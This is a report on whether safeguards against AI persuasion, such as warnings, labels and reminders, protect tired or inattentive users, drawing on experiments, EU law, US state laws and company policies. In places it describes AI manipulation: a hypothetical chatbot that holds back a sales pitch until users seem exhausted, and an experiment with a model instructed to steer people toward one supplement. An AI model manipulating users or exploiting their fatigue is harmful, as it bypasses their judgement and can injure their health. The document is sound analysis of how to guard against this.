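# Whether AI persuasion safeguards fail for tired, distracted or unmotivated users

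## AI persuasion and the kinds of safeguard against it

AI persuasion is an AI system's influence on what people believe or do. It can come from a chatbot set up to campaign or sell, or from an assistant answering an ordinary question. Developers and regulators have responded with safeguards such as labels on AI-written text, warnings that the system makes mistakes, and limits on what the model will say. Many of these work only if the user pays attention, but people often turn to chatbots when they are tired, distracted or unmotivated.

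Someone who cannot sleep might use their phone late at night to ask a chatbot whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a prescription drug. The chatbot gives a confident, six-paragraph answer that is wrong on one important point. Below it, a line in small grey type warns that the chatbot can make mistakes and suggests asking a pharmacist. The person reads the first paragraph, skims the rest and orders the supplement. The warning could only help a user who read it, thought it applied to this answer and acted on it. How well do such safeguards protect people who are too tired, distracted or unmotivated to do so?

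The case is invented but plausible. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Questions about users' own symptoms and emotional health rose in the evening and at night, when most users were on their phones, and medications, supplements and treatments were the most common topic in conversations about managing a condition. The logs cannot show who was tired. A more widely quoted figure, from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), is that seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations happen outside clinic hours, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gives clinic hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., so if clinics open five days a week, 73 percent of the week falls outside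 those hours anyway.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The definitions that best fit this question come from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. It defines "persuasion" as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and divides it by how the influence works. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to think them over. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it works by forcibly restricting a person's options.

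Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it does not respect the person's deliberation. They call this "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs only if the manipulation changes a belief or action and the change is bad for the person.

Under their account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence "withstands their rational scrutiny", meaning the scrutiny of the particular person rather than an ideal reader. Suppose two people read the same accurate answer about a supplement. One compares the dose with the packet, looks for the evidence behind the main claim and is satisfied. The other accepts the answer because it is long and confidently worded. By this definition, only the first has been rationally persuaded. The second has not been manipulated either, at least if nobody deliberately set out to get round the reader's judgement, so this case fits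 neither category.

An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), narrows the gap but does not close it. It defines manipulative output partly by its likely effect, as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition does not mention intent. The paper adds that even good arguments do not count as rational persuasion if they are in a language the audience does not speak or in technical terms it cannot follow.

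It is debatable whether tiredness belongs with incomprehension. A speaker can usually tell which language a listener understands, but a chatbot has little evidence of whether a user is tired. A tired user could also return to the answer in the morning. El-Sayed and colleagues list a person's mental state and the timing of a message among the conditions that affect susceptibility, but their example of a mental state is loneliness, and they regard AI's use of timing as unstudied. The safest conclusion is that nobody can tell from the text alone whether an answer engaged a user's reason, because that depends partly on what the user did with the answer.

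### How persuasive AI now is

Most experiments on AI persuasion use the term in its broad sense. They measure how much people's attitudes or actions changed, and provide less evidence about whether reasoning led to the change.

For several years, those experiments suggested that AI was about as persuasive as humans. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments on an older and more varied set of AI agents, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, and found the agents as persuasive overall as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, used much stricter criteria and included only seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. They measured the difference between the two group averages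 in standard deviations (Hedges' g) and found 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09, which is not a statistically significant difference.

The results behind that average vary widely, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single fixed message instead of a conversation, and several tested GPT-3, a model from 2020. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the set was Claude Sonnet 3.7.

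*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, supported the research. Three of the experiments dealt with UK policy questions. Participants rated their attitude from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral.

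AI competed against strong human persuaders, including the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and debaters of world championship standard, who prepared in advance, practised on live participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm also took part, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points more than the control conversation. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points. The gap shrank to 4.1 points when the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

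Speed and volume seem to account for much of the AI systems' advantage. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and pace, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. This may partly explain why the older studies found parity, since an experiment with only one short message gives an AI no chance to use its speed. The newer models are also more capable.

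In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026. On the policy questions, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

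These results may not hold for tired or uninterested users. The participants were paid, had chosen to take part and spent a median of 14 minutes in each policy conversation, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a screening test for engagement. The experiments therefore show what AI can do to people who are at least taking part in the exchange, while someone skimming a phone in bed resembles the people who were excluded. Even the engaged participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on the companies that build and deploy the systems than on audiences.

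### Who has to do the work

That conclusion suggests sorting safeguards by whether they depend on the user. A user-dependent safeguard protects people only if they notice it, understand it and act on it. A model-side safeguard changes what the AI produces, whatever the user does.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Marks text as AI-generated | Notice it and adjust trust |
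| Warning | States that answers may be wrong or one-sided | Read it and apply it to this answer |
| Reminder | Repeats a label or warning during use | Keep responding to it after many repeats |
| Literacy message | Teaches how AI errs or persuades | Remember the lesson and recognise a case of it |
| Forced pause | Delays the answer or the user's decision | Think during the delay |
| Truthfulness constraint | Trains or instructs the model to avoid false claims | Nothing |
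| Refusal | Stops the model from helping with some requests | Nothing |
| Calibrated wording | Matches the model's stated confidence to the evidence | Take in the difference between "may" and "will" |
| Test before release | Finds manipulative behaviour so that developers can fix it | Nothing |

Two rows of the table are hard to classify because the developer supplies the safeguard but it still depends on the user's attention. A forced pause happens whether or not the user wants it, but the user can spend those ten seconds looking at something else. With calibrated wording, the developer trains or instructs the model to write "the evidence for this is weak" about a supplement, for example, but a reader who takes in only the supplement's name gets little from it. Calibrated wording still has an advantage over a disclaimer at the foot of the screen, because the doubt is in the sentence the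 person is reading.

Safeguards that require nothing from the user can still be unreliable. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss several that developers could apply, including instructions telling the model not to manipulate and classifiers that detect manipulative text. They describe the instructions as fragile and unpredictable. A refusal can also block a harmless question. Unlike the failure of a warning, these failures come from the model or the developer's choices, not from how alert the user is.

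Tests before release can also leave out the user. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) ranks five methods from least to most demanding: checking whether a model refuses to influence people, running it against simulated users, having experts attack it, monitoring real use, and running randomised trials with human participants. The first two are the most common. They can reveal a persuasive argument in the model's output, but Gausen points out that the argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the setting they read it in. Akbulut and colleagues did use human participants, and one of their tasks came close to the case of the sleepless user. In it, people chose between two fictitious supplements after talking to a model that had been instructed to favour one of them. Even so, such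 a trial reveals little about tired people unless the researchers recruit them, or tire participants on purpose.

### Three meanings of failure

A safeguard that "fails" for tired or distracted people can do so in three different senses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false claim about a supplement convinces 20 of every 100 alert readers and 40 of every 100 tired ones. A developer then adds a warning, and the claim now convinces only 10 of every 100 alert readers.

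If the figure for tired readers stays at 40, the warning has no effect on them. If it drops to 36, the warning helps them, but less than it helps others. If it drops to 30, the warning works equally well for both groups, with ten fewer people misled in each. Three times as many tired readers as alert ones are still misled, however, because more of them were misled without the warning.

Each claim needs different evidence. To show that a warning does nothing for tired people, an experiment must include enough of them to rule out a modest benefit, because a small study can miss a real effect. To show that the warning helps tired people less than rested people, researchers must measure its effect in both groups and compare the two, which usually takes a far larger sample. To test the claim about exposure, they must also know how each group fares with no safeguard. The right remedy depends on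 which claim is true. A warning that does nothing needs replacing, while one that works equally well for everyone may be worth keeping alongside a measure that reduces the number of false claims people see.

The choice of scale can make these cases hard to tell apart. Suppose a warning cuts the number of people misled from 20 to 10 in one group and from 40 to 30 in a tired group. A researcher who counts people would call the two effects equal, because each group has 10 fewer people misled. A researcher who works in proportions would report that the warning did less for the tired group, where it cut the number by a quarter rather than half.

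It is also unclear whether tired people are more susceptible to persuasion to begin with. Persuasion researchers distinguish a central route, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral one, in which they rely on simple cues such as confidence. Tiredness may make people rely more on cues, but it may also make them miss much of the message. The person who stopped after one paragraph out of six missed the warning, but also missed five paragraphs of persuasion.

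## The user that laws and company policies assume

Any law that relies on warnings makes assumptions about the people who will read them. European Union consumer law makes its assumption explicit by protecting the "average consumer", who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Someone skimming a chatbot's answer in bed does not fit that description well. Some AI policy assumes the same careful reader, but some of the strictest rules require nothing of the user, and a few partly account for people who have stopped paying attention.

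### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5, which bans certain practices outright, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. One of these bans, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

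- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

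None of these conditions requires the user to notice anything. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Under the guidelines, the ban also protects people who know that a system is trying to influence them but cannot resist it. A label helps only if knowing about the influence is enough to resist it, so the law is more realistic on this point.

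The guidelines also come close to describing a tired user. The European Commission writes that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence". One of its examples is a system that draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. A second is a seller that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A chatbot would be doing much the same thing if it inferred from the hour and the typing errors that someone was exhausted, and held its sales pitch until then.

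The supplement case is harder because the chatbot was simply wrong. The ban can apply even if nobody intended manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative behaviour in training. But the guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. They also suggest that a system that sometimes makes false statements by accident may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has properly informed users of its limitations and built in safeguards. A warning can therefore help a company's legal position even if a user never reads it.

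That exemption applies only if the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. A general-purpose chatbot with no official medical purpose may still answer health questions all night, as Microsoft's usage logs show. The guidelines do not settle whether that counts as deployment in health.

The word "impairing" creates another difficulty. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Many rested people would struggle to meet that standard. A tired person may fall short of it before the conversation begins, so a regulator would have to show that the system made that person appreciably less able to make an informed decision. The guidelines also exclude distortions that come from outside the system and that the company could not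 reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by events in the user's private life.

A company could argue that a bad night's sleep is such an outside cause. One could reply that the company can foresee that some users will be tired, even if it cannot tell which ones. For example, it can see how many people use its chatbot at 3 a.m. In the guidelines' example of a well-being chatbot, it is enough that the provider could expect "certain users" to follow dangerous exercise advice and took no suitable steps to prevent it.

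Regulators normally judge a system's effect on an "average" individual within the group it targets. This could help a tired person if a company aimed its system at people who cannot sleep, because the average member of that group would be tired. If a product is aimed at everyone, though, the average user is presumably awake and fairly alert. Where manipulation is highly personalised, or an average is otherwise hard to apply, regulators may instead examine the system's effect on a particular person.

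Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. Buying a useless supplement would rarely be enough, but a dangerous interaction with a prescription drug might be. The guidelines include injuries and serious effects on health, but exclude minor harms such as bruises or temporary discomfort. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. In their own experiments, they also count outcomes that fall short of significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. The Act makes some allowance for this in recital 29, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which includes harms that accumulate over time.

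A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with any of these points.

### Why tiredness is not on the list of vulnerabilities

The neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), prohibits AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that materially distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the European Commission treats this list as closed.

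The age category does not cover a tired forty-year-old. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment, so a chronic illness that causes exhaustion might qualify, but one sleepless night would not. The third category also usually means stable characteristics, such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority. However, the guidelines include some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment, heavy debt and migration status, so tiredness is excluded for some reason other than being temporary.

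The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act exclude loneliness from the list of protected vulnerabilities because anyone may experience it and it is not specifically social or economic. The same reasoning rules out fatigue, boredom and distraction. The guidelines add that exploiting loneliness could still fall under the general ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), and the same is presumably true of exploiting tiredness.

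Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has no such condition, because the people it protects, such as children, already have a reduced ability to make one. The Commission explains that they "cannot protect themselves as other adults might do". This is the clearest sign in the guidelines that legislators expect other adults to protect themselves. The law makes no similar allowance for adults whose ability is reduced by exhaustion.

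One practical argument for leaving tiredness out of a ban is that a company usually cannot tell who is tired, and might have to watch users closely to find out. It can more easily avoid targeting people in debt, and can often find out a user's age. A ban that covered every passing state could also apply to almost anyone at some point in the day. This argument supports limiting what companies must detect, but it is a much weaker defence of a company that has already detected tiredness and chosen to exploit it.

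The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines mention fatigue as a risk to road or air safety rather than to judgement. The guidelines describe systems that detect drowsy drivers and tell them to rest as beneficial. Recital 18 of the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition, with systems that monitor tired pilots and drivers as its example. Companies must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but because of this exclusion, that duty does not appear to cover a system that detects only whether someone is tired.

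### The duty to disclose AI

Article 50 of the AI Act depends much more on the user. It sets out four transparency duties. The European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains them.

| Duty | Who must do it | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | Providers, who develop the system | 2 August 2026 |
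| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use | Deployers, who use the system professionally | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

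All four now apply. The extra months for older systems come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not extend to chatbot disclosure or deepfake labels. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the text of guidelines on the article just before the deadline, but put off formal adoption until translations into every EU language were ready. The guidelines would apply only once formally adopted.

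A chatbot's provider must clearly notify people that they are dealing with an AI, from the start of their first interaction. The European Commission expects the notice to help people make informed decisions about the interaction and "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". To do this, users must see the notice, know what AI origin implies about reliability, and apply that knowledge to what follows. The Commission's explanation does not mention repeating the notice, and someone may be using the same chatbot half asleep months after reading it.

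Under the exception for obvious cases, a provider must judge whether it would be obvious that a system is AI to an average person who is "reasonably well-informed, circumspect, and observant". The Commission wants companies to use the exception sparingly because it deprives people of information. *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the guidelines by the law firm William Fry, adds that the assessment should take account of vulnerable users and of how well the audience understands digital technology and AI. Those considerations lower the level of expertise a provider can assume, but they do not clearly lower the level of attention.

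Article 50 would change very little for the sleepless user in any case. People who open a chatbot app generally know that they are talking to AI. They need to know that the answer they got is wrong, and none of the four duties requires a company to tell them. The machine-readable mark does not help, because only software reads it. The label on public-interest text applies only to published text, not to private answers.

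In a footnote to its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission accepts that deceptive techniques may still significantly affect people despite information notices, and that the ban on manipulation could then apply. Article 5, which contains that ban, is therefore a backstop for the disclosure rules in Article 50. But a company can fail to protect an inattentive person without doing anything serious enough to trigger the ban.

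### The average consumer

The careful reader assumed in Article 50 comes from EU consumer law. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the idea to a 1979 judgment in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, preferred informing consumers to banning commercial practices. The standard now applies under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits misleading and aggressive selling. A practice is generally unfair if it materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer, but not if it would distort only the behaviour of someone less circumspect than average, such as a "very credulous or naïve" person.

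In 2024 the Court had to consider how rational this average person is. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers optional insurance when they signed for a loan, and some of it covered risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority argued that the presentation led people to see the loan and the insurance as inseparable. It fined the bank €4.7 million and wanted a seven-day gap between the two contracts. In judging how serious the offence was, it noted that people seeking loans often need money quickly.

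The bank challenged the decision, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the concept of the average consumer should go beyond the perfectly rational actor of traditional economics. The Court replied, in effect, that its average consumer had never been perfectly rational. A "reasonably" observant person can still have cognitive biases that impair their decisions. But the Court refused to treat every risk of bias as proof of unfairness. Hinrichs and De Hert report that it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. They consider this a high threshold and the judgment a "very cautious" change.

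The Italian court had asked about cognitive biases rather than tiredness, so the judgment leaves the status of fatigue open. A lawyer could argue that fatigue is another constraint of the same kind, and earlier rulings give some support. The Court had already accepted that people pay more attention to some kinds of product than others, and that a trader can mislead them by overemphasising some information even when none is missing. In a case about food packaging, it accepted that the pictures on a packet might mislead people despite a correct list of ingredients. Similarly, a grey disclaimer beneath six confidently worded paragraphs from an AI might not stop them from misleading users.

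These rulings allow for how people ordinarily shop, but they do not create a separate standard for someone who is more tired or distracted than usual. The Court did not take up the suggestion that vulnerability is a condition everyone experiences. Hinrichs and De Hert note that some scholars most want the law to recognize this in digital markets, where companies can detect or even create people's weaknesses. In *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, Poznański also only partly approves of the judgment, although he thinks it lets courts take more account of human limitations.

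The directive has two provisions for people who fall short of the average, but neither fits ordinary tiredness easily. One protects clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee this. The other treats knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement as a sign of aggressive selling. This second provision covers temporary states, so it might apply to a seller who knew that a customer had been awake for two days with a sick child, but not to one who merely had customers at midnight.

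Experiments on tired users could help in such a case, but they would not decide it. According to the European Commission, the average-consumer test is not statistical, and nobody has to prove that a practice affected a certain percentage of people. Judges have to work out for themselves how the average consumer would typically react, although the Commission advises them to use behavioural research. Consumer law is broader than the AI Act's ban in that it has no threshold of significant harm, but narrower in that it covers only commercial practices, so it would not protect a tired voter from a political chatbot.

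The Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act, which Hinrichs and De Hert think might protect people against specific vulnerabilities online. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and national governments would have to approve any proposal before it became law. Hinrichs and De Hert question how far the Commission will go, given its recent turn towards deregulation.

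### Reminders in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that make some allowance for people who have been talking to a chatbot for hours. Both laws apply to companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, and both rely on reminders.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It requires this notice at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. As enacted, it requires a notice to adults only if a "reasonable person" would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and every three hours it must repeat this and suggest a break. Both laws also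 require operators to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

Rules that require a repeated notice allow for people who forget, or stop thinking about, what they were told at the beginning. California's suggestion of a break goes further because it responds to the length of the session, but the three-hour timer doesn't measure tiredness. Someone who asks one question at 2 a.m. may be exhausted from the first minute. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI substantially shifted people's policy attitudes in a single conversation far shorter than three hours, so the reminder would have come too late.

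The reminders also state only that the chatbot is not human or that users might rest, and do not address whether its claims are true. This makes sense as a response to emotional dependence, a major concern behind both laws, but it is less useful against a false claim about a supplement. A general assistant that answers a single factual question also may not count as a companion.

### What companies ask of their models

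The companies' policies give the model more of the responsibility than most of these laws do, but they are largely voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, and note that only a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal requirements.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The December 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively. If the model obeys, this protects all users, however alert they are. The model should also express uncertainty and respect people's right to make their own decisions. These rules depend more on the user, because they help most if people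 consider the uncertainty before deciding.

OpenAI also addressed sleeplessness directly in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which described someone who had not slept for two nights, felt invincible and believed they could drive around the clock. The company wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. Two months later, it extended the *Model Spec*'s guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. These measures respond to signs of a crisis in what a person writes, but someone who is merely tired and asks a sensible question about a supplement shows none.

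ChatGPT has shown reminders to take a break during long sessions since August 2025. Like California's reminders, these depend on the user to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that the model's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. In a very long session, those safeguards may therefore weaken at about the time the user is least able to compensate.

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, contains a similar ban. Claude may influence people through evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass "rational agency". By default, Claude should treat the user as a fairly trusted "adult member of the public".

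The constitution also asks Claude to consider users' long-term well-being and how vulnerable they may be, and accepts reliance on the model only where the person would "endorse" it "on reflection". For a tired user, that means asking what they would think when rested. Someone might be happy to have relied on Claude for a recipe without checking it, but not for information about a drug interaction. Claude still has to make this judgement about a person it knows little about.

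Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds at which a model's abilities require closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe, large-scale harm. The threshold concerns what a model can do across many people and doesn't specify how it should treat a tired user.

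A company's policy also depends on how the users in its tests respond. Akbulut and colleagues expanded on work that Google DeepMind had already reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model under the framework. They recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, asked each one to exchange at least five messages with the model, and compared them with people who read information cards. If tired people respond differently from these paid participants, a model could stay below the threshold in testing and still influence them more than expected.

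### Which texts assume a careful reader

| Text | The user it has in mind | What the user must do | Treatment of passing tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Usually an average member of the affected group | Nothing | Possibly covered if the system exploits it and significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Someone vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Nothing | Not covered |
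| AI Act, Article 50 | A well-informed and observant person | Notice the disclosure and adjust trust | Not addressed |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The average consumer | Take reasonable care | Arguable, but hard to prove |
| New York's companion law | Any user of a companion chatbot | Respond to repeated notices | Indirect, through a three-hour timer |
| California's SB 243 | A reasonable person, or a known minor | Respond to notices | Indirect, and for minors only |
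| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Someone entitled to make their own decisions | Weigh what the model tells them | Covered if there are signs of a crisis |
| Anthropic's constitution | A fairly trusted adult | Weigh what the model tells them | Left to the model's judgement |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No particular user | Nothing | Not addressed |

The premise that safety policy assumes a deliberating user is therefore right about Article 50 and mostly right about consumer law, whose average person has limits but is reasonably attentive. It is wrong about Article 5, which gives the user no task. The two state laws fall in between, since they are written for users whose attention lapses but rely on regaining that attention. The company documents mostly place duties on the model, although the *Model Spec* and the constitution both leave the final judgement to the user.

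The rules that depend least on users are also the hardest to invoke. Article 5 requires a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm, and Google DeepMind's threshold requires harm on a severe scale. Disclosure duties apply far more widely, but they work only if someone pays attention. Both kinds of rule offer little protection to a tired adult who reads a confident answer that is wrong but not deceptive, and who already knows that it came from AI. The main protection left is how the company has trained the model.

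## How motivation and attention change the way a message persuades

Psychologists were studying whether inattention makes people easier or harder to persuade decades before chatbots existed, mostly with students who heard or read messages about university policy. The best-known theory is the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), which the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and 1980s. It describes how the amount of thought people give a message changes which parts persuade them. An older account by the American psychologist William McGuire first considers whether people take in the message at all.

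### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct attitudes. An attitude is a general evaluation, such as thinking that a supplement is worth taking. Nobody has time to examine every message, so people have to choose which ones to think about carefully.

Petty and Cacioppo call this careful thought "elaboration", which means examining a message's arguments and relating them to what one already knows about the issue. Elaboration runs along a continuum from no thought about the arguments to full consideration of every one. In their example, a US Treasury secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and recalculates their own taxes under the new system. Another supports the reform simply because they trust the secretary.

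A person's place on the continuum depends on their motivation and their ability to think about the message. People are more motivated when the topic affects them personally, when they feel responsible for the outcome, or when they have a high need for cognition, which means they tend to enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers have since measured this trait in AI users. Ability depends on such things as distraction, prior knowledge and how easy the message is to understand. High motivation cannot make up for a lack of ability. Someone who cares a great deal whether a supplement is safe but cannot follow the pharmacology may have to go by how authoritative the answer seems. Tiredness presumably reduces ability and may also reduce motivation.

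When motivation and ability are both high, persuasion mostly follows the central route, and the outcome depends on what people think of the arguments. When either is low, it mostly follows the peripheral route, and cues such as the source's expertise matter more. The two routes are ends of a continuum, so someone can be influenced by both arguments and cues.

Elaboration also differs from mental effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the subject and checks each possible answer against that knowledge. The other has not studied and guesses "b" because the last two answers were "c". The unprepared student may be thinking hard, but about exams rather than the subject. Similarly, a user might reason that a large company would not let its chatbot give dangerous advice, without examining the claims about the supplement.

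One feature of a message can influence people in several ways. Consider the length of a six-paragraph chatbot answer:

- It can act as a cue, because a long answer looks well researched.
- It can change how much people think, for example by putting them off reading.
- It can bias their thinking, if they are impressed by the length and start looking for reasons to agree.
- It can even be part of the argument, if the user wanted a complete list of side effects and the answer provides one.

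The same content can also persuade different people in different ways. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists 20 reasons to buy a brand. An older smoker who is worried about tar might weigh the reasons, while a teenage non-smoker might just be impressed that there are 20 of them.

People who think more about a message do not necessarily judge it fairly. A couple comparing mortgages want the best loan and have little reason to favour a particular bank, but parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent have much more to lose if the answer is yes. A user who already wants to buy a supplement might read every word of a chatbot's answer and still notice only the reasons to buy it.

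According to the model, attitude changes that come mainly from weighing arguments should last longer, predict behaviour better and resist opposing arguments better than changes that come mainly from cues. Petty and Cacioppo's explanation is that weighing an argument connects the new attitude to a person's other knowledge, and that people may feel more confident in a view they remember thinking through. Cues can also produce lasting attitudes, but usually only with repetition. Even a short-lived attitude can last long enough to affect a decision, as when someone orders a supplement a minute after reading about it.

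### The classic experiments

Researchers cannot observe elaboration directly, so they often infer it from how much argument quality affects persuasion. They write a strong and a weak version of the same message, then vary how motivated or distracted people are. The strong version should be much more persuasive than the weak one when people think carefully. This gap should shrink when they don't, because they notice fewer merits in the strong arguments and fewer flaws in the weak ones.

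In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), Petty, Wells and Brock tested two explanations of why distraction sometimes increases persuasion. One was that people who work hard to follow a message justify the effort by agreeing with it, so distraction should help strong and weak messages alike. The other was that distraction disrupts whatever thoughts a message would normally provoke. Students listened to either a strong or a weak message about tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. The results supported the second explanation. Distraction made the weak message more persuasive, apparently because students came up with fewer counterarguments, and made the strong message less persuasive, apparently because they had fewer favourable thoughts.

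The important prediction for AI safeguards is that when people put little effort into evaluating a message, weak arguments persuade them more than they otherwise would, and strong arguments persuade them less. For example, a tired user should be easier to persuade with a poor case for a supplement and harder to dissuade with a well-reasoned warning.

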